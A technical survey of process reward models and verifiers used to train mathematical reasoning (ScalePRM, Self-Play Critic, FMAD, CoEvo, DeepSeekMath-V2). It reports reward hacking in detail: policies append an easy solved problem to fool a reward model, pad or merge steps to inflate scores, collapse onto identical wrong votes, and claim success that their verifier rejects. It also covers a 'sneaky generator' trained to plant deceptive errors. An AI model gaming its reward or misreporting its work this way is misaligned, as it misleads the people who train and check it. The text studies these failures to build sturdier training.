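A_{\text{step}} = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } A \ge 0 \text{ and the step is labelled correct} \\ A & \text{if } A < 0 \text{ and the step is labelled incorrect} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
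$$

If the PRM labelled the cancelling step incorrect, training would no longer reinforce that step in a successful solution to the 16/64 problem. Training would also no longer penalise the reduction in a failed solution that reduced the fraction properly and then multiplied wrongly.

### Appending a solved problem

The reward included a format term because training had failed without it. When the reward was just y, training with either PRM reached an average reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell almost to zero. Training with the ORM looked normal until about step 400, then collapsed too.

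The policy had learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. For example, the correct answer to a problem about the duration of a walk, including a coffee stop, was 204 minutes. The policy answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and repeated the calculation. The PRM judged the appended problem instead of the assigned one and gave the response a reward of 1.0.

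The researchers fixed this by giving no reward unless the response contains exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. This rule blocks the exploit, but they could write it only because they had noticed the exploit. They could see the collapse because they had test problems with known answers. Rahman and colleagues hope to extend the method to fields such as creative writing and research planning, where it would be much harder to recognise a reward of 1.0 as a failure.

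### Splitting and merging steps

The policy places the tags that separate its steps, so it can change the number of steps without changing the reasoning. Two of the reward formulas let it increase its reward this way, one by using more steps and the other by using fewer.

The step-augmented reward combines the verdict with the share of steps labelled correct. If the PRM accepts k of n steps,

$$
r = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid format}] \cdot \left(0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y\right)
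$$

A failed solution with four correct steps out of five gets a reward of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the policy splits the correct work into 19 steps and leaves the wrong step unchanged, the reward rises to 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. On one problem about number bases, the policy's solution grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at step 270, with the same correct answer. The longer version began with "First, we need to understand the problem" and split simple substitutions across several lines. This reward gave the worst results of the four rewards that used PRM-CoT. A minimum-based reward such as PURE's would not increase with such padding.

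Selective advantage also led to longer solutions, although its formula has no k/n term. Rahman and colleagues found that PRM-CoT struggled with long solutions and labelled few of their steps as incorrect. They concluded that most steps kept their advantage, so the selection had little effect. Under the formula, however, most steps keep their advantage only in successful solutions. In a failed solution, steps labelled correct have their negative advantage set to zero, so a policy can avoid most of the penalty for failing by writing more steps than PRM-CoT can check reliably.

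The global step reward, taken from an earlier method called TANGO, had the opposite effect. In a solution with K steps, each step earns c/K, where c is 1 if the step is labelled correct and −1 if not. The program subtracts the mean μ of all step rewards in the group, divides by their standard deviation σ, and credits step k with the sum from there to the end:

$$
A^{\text{step}}_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} \frac{c_j/K - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad A_k = 0.8\,A^{\text{verdict}} + 0.2\,A^{\text{step}}_k
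$$

Suppose μ is 0.1 and σ is 0.2. A correct solution written as one step gets a step advantage of (1 − 0.1)/0.2 = 4.5. If the policy divides it into five correct steps, each gets (0.2 − 0.1)/0.2 = 0.5, so the first step is credited with 2.5 and the last with 0.5. The policy learned to put whole solutions inside a single pair of tags, which left no separate steps to supervise. Qwen2.5-7B had done the same with one of the EPFL team's PRMs.

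Rahman and colleagues propose step penalties to remedy both the splitting under selective advantage and the merging, but give no formula for the penalties. With a penalty, the global step reward reached 41.2% on the three benchmarks, almost the same as the verdict alone.

### When agreement itself is the reward

Votes can also serve directly as the reward. Rahman and colleagues tried this by treating the most common answer among the policy's 16 solutions as correct. Accuracy at first kept pace with RLVR, but collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy began giving identical wrong answers. Training that rewarded the policy's own certainty collapsed at about the same point.

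As in He and colleagues' analysis, this reward strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. If a problem has two possible answers, the policy gives the first with probability p and three samples vote, the average push toward the first answer is proportional to

$$
F = p(1-p)(2p-1)
$$

*Co-RL* (2026) proves that the push changes direction at one half for any odd number of samples.

That accounts for wrong answers becoming entrenched one problem at a time, but not for a policy giving the same answer everywhere. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* explains the second effect by the parameters that problems share. If z_i is the log-odds of the first answer on problem i, then with N training problems

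$$
\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle
$$

where η is the learning rate, λ measures how strongly a shared preference affects each problem, and ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all problems. The first term settles each problem on its own favourite answer, but it gets weaker as N grows. The second moves all the problems together and doesn't weaken. With more problems, a small shared preference therefore has longer to grow before the individual answers are settled. The critical number of problems is roughly proportional to 1/λ², so doubling the coupling cuts it to about a quarter.

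The derivation concerns a simplified model, but it fits He and colleagues' observation that language model training was stable with up to 128 problems and led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Rahman and colleagues' training set had 17,000 problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when votes can replace verified answers, and examines whether the votes' errors have a component in common across a batch of problems. Shared errors add up in an update, whereas unrelated ones can partly cancel.

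In an extreme case reported by Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a model trained on majority votes answered 0 to every problem and still received a reward of 1.0. They also found that Qwen models coped with weak rewards in mathematics much better than Llama models did. The models that coped had steps that better supported their answers before reinforcement learning began. ScalePRM's policy was a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, so its results may not carry over to a model that starts with less reliable reasoning.

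Like uPRM, ScalePRM avoids this feedback loop by keeping the PRM fixed while the policy trains. The policy can't create agreement by itself, but it can still exploit flaws in the PRM, as the appended problems show.

### Reducing the weight of the process reward

A process reward can also be useful early in training and harmful later. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found this when they trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open Alibaba model, to edit film trailers. The model inspects footage and edits it with software tools over many turns, which play the role of steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, scored each turn +1, 0 or −1, three times, and the program averaged the scores. The advantage of turn t was

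$$
A_t = A^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_t^{\text{process}}
$$

The outcome reward scored the finished work, partly by comparison with the released trailer and partly with a different judge model. Here λ is the weight of the process reward. One run kept it at 0.5. Another lowered it between updates 20 and 30, according to

$$
\lambda(u) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3
$$

and left it at zero until training ended at update 50. At update 25 the weight was already down to 0.0625.

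| | Task score | Turns per attempt | Tool calls | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.284 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, decayed weight | 0.447 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns before delivering anything. The judge's instructions help explain this, because a turn can earn +1 for producing new, relevant information. Another look at the footage may therefore deserve its score even when the model should be finishing. uPRM's policy had the opposite problem, stopping after one valid step, but in both cases the policy could earn reward for good individual steps without completing the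 task.

Decaying the weight preserved much of the early benefit. Nearly all of the improvement over outcome rewards came from the longest task, which involved finishing the sound and transitions and took the untrained model 87 turns on average. Its score rose from 0.201 to 0.293, while the average over the three shorter tasks barely changed (0.559 to 0.568). Attempts at the long task also had the most even mix of good and bad turns, so a single reward for the whole attempt gave the least information about which turns had helped.

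Each result comes from one training run, and Zhao and colleagues chose the decay period after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. Their remedy also requires an outcome reward that remains after the process reward is gone. ScalePRM's main reward lacks this fallback because the PRM that might be exploited also supplies the verdict on the answer.

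## A critic trained against planted errors: Self-Play Critic

ScalePRM's verifier had to search whole solutions for errors that might not exist. If a model instead deliberately introduces an error into one step of a correct solution, the error's location is known in advance. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a game called Self-Play Critic on this idea. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step into a wrong one, and another copy, the critic, judges the rewritten step. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1.

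An earlier game of this kind used whole solutions. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to play two roles on grade-school mathematics problems. It earned reward as a helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier, and as a sneaky prover for convincing solutions with wrong answers. The verifier learned from answer labels to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

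The team wanted solutions to stay easy to check. When it rewarded only correct answers, people with 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging the model's work. Training with the game avoided this, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers. The team calls this loss in accuracy a legibility tax. It also suggested that sneaky provers could help train critics, and SPC does something similar with single steps.

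### One round of the game

For example, a solution to "What is 16/64 of 200?" might begin by dividing 16 and 64 by 16 to get 1/4. The generator receives the problem, any earlier steps and this step. It picks one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a wrong rule, explains how it will introduce the error, and then writes the incorrect step. It might write that 64 divided by 16 is 8, so the fraction is 1/8.

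The rewritten step could be harmless, so a program tests it with rollouts, as in Math-Shepherd. The model that wrote the original solution finishes it several times from each version of the step. The program accepts the rewritten step as an error only if at least 75% of the rollouts from the original step reach the reference answer and none from the rewritten step do. In this example, most rollouts from the step with 1/4 should reach 50, while those from the step with 1/8 should end at 25.

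The critic then reads the problem, the earlier steps and the altered step, but not the original step. It writes a short analysis and a verdict. If it accepts 1/8, the generator gets +1 and the critic gets −1. If it objects, the critic gets +1 and the generator gets −1. If the altered step fails the rollout test, the generator also gets −1, and the critic never sees the step.

This last penalty is essential, because the generator can most easily get a step past the critic by writing a correct one. Before self-play, 21.5% of the generator's rewrites passed the rollout test. When Chen and colleagues left failed rewrites out of its training data, the share fell to 12.1%.

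The generator trains on equal numbers of three outcomes: rewrites that failed the rollout test, rewrites that the critic caught, and rewrites that fooled it. Only the last counts as a win, which earns +1, while the other two earn −1, so the average reward is −1/3. Training subtracts this average from each reward, giving +4/3 for a win and −2/3 for a loss. The critic's games also include unaltered steps from solutions with right answers, so it can't win by rejecting everything.

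### Errors the filter excludes

The strict rollout test keeps most harmless rewrites from counting as errors. A valid step could still count as one if the solver fails every time it continues from that step, but this should be rare when the solver succeeds from the original step at least 75% of the time. The test also discards any real error that the solver recovers from even once.

Invalid steps that still lead to the right answer almost never pass. If the generator writes "cancel the sixes to get 1/4", the rollouts still reach 50 and the generator gets −1, even though it is instructed to make subtle errors and this is one. Training therefore discourages such steps.

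The unaltered steps can also be wrong, because SPC, like SCAN, treats steps from solutions with right answers as correct. If a solver cancels the sixes itself, the critic can lose by objecting. The critic may still learn that the rule is invalid from problems such as 16/65 of 130, where cancelling gives a wrong answer.

Zheng and colleagues found flawed steps in about half of the solutions with correct answers at the highest difficulty level, and newer models still make such errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a reasoning error. They also warn that planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes models actually make.

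SPC's filter also limits the difficulty of the problems. Chen and colleagues dropped any problem that a solver failed on all of its first four attempts, and took about 90% of the data from problems it solved once or twice. On those problems, a step with a 75% success rate must come when the attempt is already more likely than usual to succeed. The critic therefore probably trains on few of the steps where solvers get stuck.

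In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) later confirmed planted errors without rollouts. Their program compares the altered step with a reference solution, checking how similar the texts are and whether the nouns, numbers and order of operations match. An error can then count even if it leaves the final answer unchanged. In one of their examples, a solver evaluates a fraction at x = 1 by cancelling a factor that equals zero there, and still gets the right answer. Their PRM flagged the step, while a PRM trained on search results missed it.

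That is only one example, and comparing texts can misjudge steps. The program might accept cancelling the sixes in 16/64 because it involves nearly the same numbers as dividing by 16, and it might count a valid but unusual method as an error. The PRM also missed misapplied theorems, such as a test for alternating series used on a series that does not alternate. Juneja and colleagues report that solvers guided by their PRM scored an average of 3.4 points higher than solvers guided by the strongest rival PRM, but a plain average of the scores they list gives a difference of 2.3 points.

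### What the critic learned

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, each shown with only the text before it. Each score below is the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of errors caught, so guessing scores 50%. DeltaBench contains long solutions by reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

| Benchmark | Base model | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
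|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 62.8% | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K | 52.8% | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| DeltaBench | 48.2% | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |

The errors in these benchmarks come from ordinary model solutions, so practice on planted errors carries over to natural ones. But the ProcessBench figures are not comparable with the F1 scores in earlier sections, which require a checker to judge a whole solution correctly. On PRM800K, the final critic accepts 74.8% of correct steps. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept every step of a correct ten-step solution only about 5% of the time.

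The averages don't show that most of the improvement on DeltaBench and PRM800K came from fewer false alarms, even though self-play was meant to teach the critic to find subtle errors. On DeltaBench, the share of correct steps the critic accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, while the share of errors it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. On PRM800K, both shares rose, but the first rose by 7.0 points and the second by only 2.7.

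The team also used the critic to guide three solvers. Each solver writes one step at a time, and the critic judges each step. If the critic rejects a step, the solver tries again, up to five times. In the table, "vote" means a majority vote over five solutions, and the PRM is the one that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K.

| Solver and benchmark | Alone | SPC | Vote | Vote with PRM | Vote with SPC |
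|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 47.0% | 54.5% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH-500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 82.0% | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 87.7% | 92.3% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 4.3% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 14.4% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 53.8% | 52.6% | 70.0% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

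On MATH-500, combining SPC with a vote gave the best result for every solver. The AIME results are much noisier because the competition has only 30 problems. Qwen2.5-32B's rise from 16.7% to 23.3% means it solved two more problems. Five solutions with SPC also take more computation than five without it, because of the critiques and rewritten steps.

These experiments never used the critic to reward a policy during training. The sneaky generator exposes the critic to some deceptive errors, but a policy could learn other exploits, such as the appended problems that fooled ScalePRM's reward model.

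### Why the players must be evenly matched

After the first round, the new critic missed only 13.2% of the new generator's confirmed errors. Chen and colleagues then trained on the data from this match and the first round combined. The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%.

One reason is that lopsided games produce few useful examples. The critic writes four critiques of each planted error, and the team pairs right verdicts with wrong ones on the same step. These pairs helped in the first round, when accuracy reached 76.8% with them and 75.0% without. A step can supply a pair only if the critic's verdicts differ. If each verdict is wrong with probability e, the chance of this is

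$$
1 - e^4 - (1-e)^4
$$

This is 43% for e = 0.132 and 78% for e = 0.325. The real shares are probably lower, because the critic misjudges some steps almost every time and others almost never.

The second value is how often the generator fooled the original critic, 32.5%. The team therefore had the new generator play the original critic, combined the data from both rounds, and trained the original critic on all of it. This produced the final critic, which was 77.7% accurate. A shortage of useful examples would explain why the uneven match didn't improve the critic, but not why accuracy fell by almost five points. Chen and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the drop.

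Pairing players from different rounds solved the immediate problem, but the results don't show that the game can keep improving the players. There were only two rounds, and the second added 0.9 points on ProcessBench. The generator's success rate against the original critic was 20.6% at the start, 32.5% after one round and 30.3% after two. The share of its steps that passed the rollout test rose from 21.5% to 33.6%, but in the second round it did not get better at hiding its errors from the critic.

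Kirchner and colleagues also had trouble with badly matched players. Their training worked when the verifier's pretraining compute was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, it was unstable. When the two were equal, the verifier did not become more robust in later rounds, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict its mistakes. They could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these problems. SPC's players also improved despite being the same size, so there may be no general rule about relative size.

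### The step labels behind the game

SPC needs no new human labels for the planted errors, but both players trained on the human labels in PRM800K before the game began. The abstract's claim that the game eliminates the need for manual step-level annotation is therefore true only of the planted errors.

To train the generator, the team found pairs of correct and incorrect steps that follow the same partial solution. GPT-4 explained how to turn one into the other, which produced 13,000 training examples. To train the critic, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote critiques of labelled steps, and GPT-4o shortened them. The team kept the 21,800 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels. Two rounds of self-play then added about 13,200 examples for the critic.

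The labelled stage accounts for most of the critic's gain over the base model, with 8.0 of the 14.9 points on ProcessBench and 18.2 of the 23.0 on PRM800K. None of the experiments starts the game from players without this training, so it's unclear whether the game would work without step labels. The body of the paper makes a more careful claim, that self-play works "without the need for additional human annotations".

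SPC might need fewer labels if it started from a stronger model. The distilled reasoning model that drafted the critiques scores 75.2% on ProcessBench when only prompted to judge steps, well above SPC's critic before self-play and 2.5 points below the final one. But its critiques are much longer and often don't end in a clear verdict. Even with a stronger starting model, SPC would need reference answers for its rollouts.

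### Debating every step: FMAD

*Debate4MATH* (Zhang and Xiong, 2025) has two models debate an existing step instead of planting an error. One debater argues that the step is correct or useful, and the other argues that it is wrong or unhelpful. After two rounds, a weaker judge picks a winner and gives a confidence from 0% to 100%. The winner's position becomes the step's label, and the confidence becomes its probability. Zhang and Xiong used this method, called FMAD, to label 46,290 steps, with two copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the debaters and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge.

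The label mixes whether a step is valid with whether it is useful. In one example, the task is to find the values of k for which an equation has exactly two roots, and the solution considers the case k = 0. The second debater argued that this case adds no useful information. Even if that were true, it would not make the step wrong. The judge sided with the first debater, with 85% confidence.

A larger problem is that all the steps come from the official solutions to GSM8K and MATH, where errors should be rare. A "wrong" label will therefore usually mean that the step seemed unhelpful or that the judge made a mistake. This gives a reward model few examples of the errors that a policy would make.

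The debaters and the judge also see the final answer, which can distort their verdicts. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models flawed physics solutions to check, with and without the correct answer. The models relied heavily on whether a solution's answer matched the one they were given. Seeing the correct answer raised the share of flawed solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the solution's own answer was wrong, but brought no improvement when it was right. In a further test with seven of the models, the researchers presented a solution's wrong answer as the correct one, and the share caught was 66 points lower than when they showed the true answer.

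Zhang and Xiong trained a reward model on the debates and compared it with three others on MATH-500. The first column gives results for using the reward model to check solutions from Llama-3-8B, and the second gives results for using it to train the policy.

| Reward model | Checking solutions | Training the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | – |
| ORM | 27.4% | 28.0% |
| PRM | 30.6% | 35.4% |
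| Math-Shepherd | 31.9% | 42.9% |
| Debate | 25.8% | 45.1% |

The debate model was the worst at checking solutions but the best at training a policy. Zhang and Xiong attribute the training result to the model's detailed feedback on each step, but this doesn't explain why the same feedback helped so little in checking. The evaluation measures only final answers, so it can't show whether the debate labels identify bad steps.

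### Sending disputes to a rule checker: CoEvo

In FMAD, a persuasive debater can win with a bad argument. *CoEvo* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) uses disagreement only to find questionable steps, and leaves the verdict to a program that applies fixed rules. The tasks are diagnosing faults in ventilation systems, diagnosing diseases and reasoning about legal cases. A single 8B model writes new problems and solves them, and the program confirms that each problem has a definite answer.

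The model writes several solutions to each problem in a structured format, so that the program can read every step as a claim with stated premises. The checker first tests each step against the general rules. It then looks for disputes, where two solutions make incompatible claims. For example, one might blame cold air on a stuck valve and the other on a faulty sensor. The challenger has to name a rule and a query that would separate the two explanations, and the checker runs the query on the details of the case. The reward for a solution is

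$$
R = R_{\text{answer}} + w_1 R_{\text{rules}} + w_2 R_{\text{disputes}}
$$

The first term requires both a correct conclusion and enough steps to support it. In the second, a step earns +1 for following the rules and −1 for breaking them. In the third, a disputed claim earns +1 if the checker upholds the claim and −1 if the checker overturns it. The reward is 0 wherever the checker cannot decide. Disputes that lack evidence can be raised again later in a new problem that supplies it.

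Disagreement between solutions predicted errors well. Between 42% and 46% of disputed steps were wrong, compared with 7% to 11% of similar steps on which the solutions agreed. But agreed steps can still contain many of the errors because there are more of them. If a fifth of all steps were disputed, and 44% of disputed steps and 9% of agreed steps were wrong, about 45% of the errors would be in the agreed steps. The general rule check can catch some of these.

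With the checker as judge, 92.7% of the final model's solutions on ventilation faults were correct in both conclusion and reasoning. The figure was 88.3% with a learned PRM as judge and 78.8% with a vote among the model's own solutions. Running the detailed checks on every step cost 3.4 times as much and did not improve the result.

Averaged over the three fields, training on outcomes alone raised the accuracy of the model's conclusions from 37.6% to 73.1%, but the share of fully correct solutions rose only from 26.3% to 32.2%, so a right answer often did not mean sound reasoning. CoEvo reached 87.7% and 82.1% on the same two measures. The scoring program uses rules from the same body of knowledge as the training checker, which favors CoEvo, but experts who did not know which method had produced a solution agreed with about 90% of the program's verdicts.

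Instead of step labels, CoEvo uses three rule sets that took 130 expert hours to build. Its checker can be only as accurate and complete as those rules.

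## Critics trained on whole-proof grades: DeepSeekMath-V2

Many mathematical proofs have no final answer to check and no rule set like CoEvo's. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts grade whole proofs and trained a model to predict the grades and list the faults behind them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the system in November 2025.

### Right grades for invented reasons

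The team collected 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote and revised candidate proofs, and mathematicians graded a random sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a critical gap.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists any faults and predicts the grade. If the expert's grade is s and the prediction is s′, the reward is

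$$
R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|
$$

where the first factor checks only that the response has the required parts.

An expert's grade can penalise errors that an answer label misses. If a solution to "What is 16/64 of 200?" cancels the sixes and gets the correct answer, 50, an expert would probably grade it 0. But the grade doesn't show which step is wrong, and the reward doesn't depend on the verifier's reasons. A verifier that matched that 0 for the false reason that "1/4 of 200 is not 50" would earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues identified this as a critical weakness, because the verifier could predict the right grade for any flawed proof while inventing the faults.

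Their remedy is meta-verification. A second model, the meta-verifier, reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the grade. To train it, experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses on the same three-level scale, and the model learned to predict those grades. Its score then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

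$$
R_V = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}
$$

In the example, the invented arithmetic error should now earn 0, while an analysis that objects to the cancelling should earn 1.

On held-out proofs, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, and the verifier had trained on the meta-verifier's scores, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly. Having experts grade the new analyses would be a stronger test.

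Meta-verification assumes that checking a named fault is easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, using gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on research-level proofs. They measured how well its judgments separated good cases from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged whether a specific proposed error was real and serious.

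### Rewarding the writer for admitting faults

The model that writes proofs starts as a copy of the trained verifier and learns from the verifier's grades. When the team first asked a writer to produce a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

$$
R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}\big)
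$$

Here, s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the grade the writer gives itself, and the last factor is the meta-verification score of the self-assessment. The table assumes a well-formatted response and a perfect meta-verification score.

| Verifier's grade | Writer's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
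| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal error earns a reward of 0.24 instead of 0, but repairing it earns much more. The verifier grades the proof separately from the self-assessment, so admitting the error doesn't lower the proof's grade.

The reward measures honesty by agreement with the verifier. If the writer reports a fault that the verifier misses, doing so can reduce its reward by up to 0.24, as in the second row. The formula also gives the writer no incentive to express doubt. Suppose the writer estimates that the verifier will give 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Leaving meta-verification aside, the self-assessment earns an average of 0.144 for claiming 1, 0.12 for claiming 0.5, and 0.096 for claiming 0, so the writer maximizes its expected reward by claiming complete success.

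### Labels from repeated readings

As the writer improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to grade its proofs. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced them entirely:

1. The verifier reads each proof n times independently.
2. Whenever a reading reports faults, the meta-verifier checks that analysis m times. The objection stands if a majority of the checks confirm it.
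3. The program looks at the readings that gave the lowest grade. If at least k of their objections stand, the proof gets that grade. If no objection from any reading stands, the proof gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Suppose each reading has a 30% chance of catching a certain flaw, independently of the others. The chance that eight readings all miss it is

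$$
0.7^8 \approx 0.058
$$

so about 6% of proofs with such a flaw would get the label 1. If k is 2 and the meta-verifier confirms every real objection, about 74% would get a lower grade and the other 20% would be left without an automatic label. A majority vote, like ScalePRM's vote on steps, would be a poor choice here, since five or more of the eight readings would catch the flaw only 6% of the time.

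The m checks protect sound proofs from false objections. If each reading of a sound proof has a 10% chance of reporting a nonexistent fault, at least one of eight readings will report one 57% of the time. If each of five checks wrongly confirms such a fault with probability 0.2, a majority will confirm it about 6% of the time. Only 4.5% of sound proofs would then receive at least one confirmed false objection, and about 0.1% would receive two.

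Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels aligned well with expert judgments in quality checks, without giving a rate.

### Flaws that every reading misses

The 6% figure depends on the readings being independent. Suppose instead that the verifier never recognises a fifth of all flaws and catches each of the others 37.5% of the time. The average is still 30%, but the share that escapes eight readings is now

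$$
0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.625^8 \approx 0.22
$$

More readings hardly help. With the shared blind spot, 64 readings still miss one flaw in five, whereas they would miss about one in eight billion if their errors were independent. Meta-verification can't help either, because there is no objection for it to check. The flawed proof gets the label 1, and the next round of training rewards the verifier for accepting it.

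Results from a similar verifier show how far from independent repeated readings are in practice. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on expert annotations and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight readings.

| | One reading | Eight readings, if independent | Eight readings, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected | 77.0% | over 99.99% | 85.0% |
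| Sound proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |

The test set had only 94 proofs, but the gaps are far too large to be noise. The readings mostly gave the same verdicts, which kept sound proofs from being rejected but also allowed 15% of the flawed ones to pass.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways models miss errors. Some models repeat the proof's flawed reasoning in their own analysis and approve it. Others supply a missing argument themselves, then accept the proof as if the argument had been there. A model could make either mistake every time it reads the proof.

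Changing the instructions can expose some of these errors. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that help gpt-oss-120b find the errors in 140 flawed olympiad proofs. One prompt made use of the second habit by telling the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. Together, 12 prompts found 137 of the errors, while the strictest prompt alone found 108. These figures are optimistic because the search used the same proofs, and some of the prompts rejected many sound proofs. Still, the results suggest that the model misses many errors because of how it is told to read a proof, not because it is unable to find them.

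Dividing the proof is another way to vary the readings. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models check the whole proof, then its halves, then smaller parts, and reject the proof at the first error. This found errors more efficiently than repeatedly rereading the whole proof, while majority voting brought almost no improvement.

DeepSeek's setup makes shared blind spots more likely because one model learned both verification and meta-verification, and each proof writer starts from a verifier. The expert grades at the start of training may also have missed some errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 olympiad proofs that human graders had marked as correct but GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine and a minor error in another nine, while its other two objections were baseless. But 18 of 20 objections from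 a small Qwen3 model were baseless, so objections deserve this much trust only when they come from a strong model.

### Scores from people and from the verifier

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times. It then rewrites the proofs with the highest average grades to address the faults found. It repeats this up to 16 times, or until a proof passes all 64 gradings. Human experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs.

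| Competition | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, while the best human contestant scored 90. Experts also graded it on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems from Google DeepMind. The model beat DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half.

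These results are good evidence that training against the verifier produced correct proofs, not just proofs that the verifier scored highly. The proofs that experts judged to be full solutions had also passed all 64 readings, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its own work. But the three competitions contain only 24 problems, which resemble the contest problems used in training.

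The system's own verifier supplied the remaining scores. It judged eight proofs for each of 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, and DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas. It also graded proofs for 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, and the average grade rose substantially as the model repeatedly revised them. In both tests, the writer had been trained to satisfy the same verifier that graded it, which gave it an advantage over the other companies' models. The verifier also decided by majority vote, so a flaw found in 30% of readings would usually pass.

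### Proof verifiers in 2026

Kong and colleagues tested newer models as verifiers on 888 model-written proofs for university courses and doctoral exams. Experts had marked the errors in each proof. F1 means the same as on ProcessBench. For the last column, the model also had to give the right reasons.

| Model | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | F1, verdict only | F1, with reasons |
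|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Most of the models were too lenient, and many correct verdicts came with incorrect or incomplete reasons, the weakness that meta-verification targets. The benchmark overrepresents proofs on which an earlier verifier gave conflicting verdicts when run repeatedly, so the models would probably do better on ordinary proofs.

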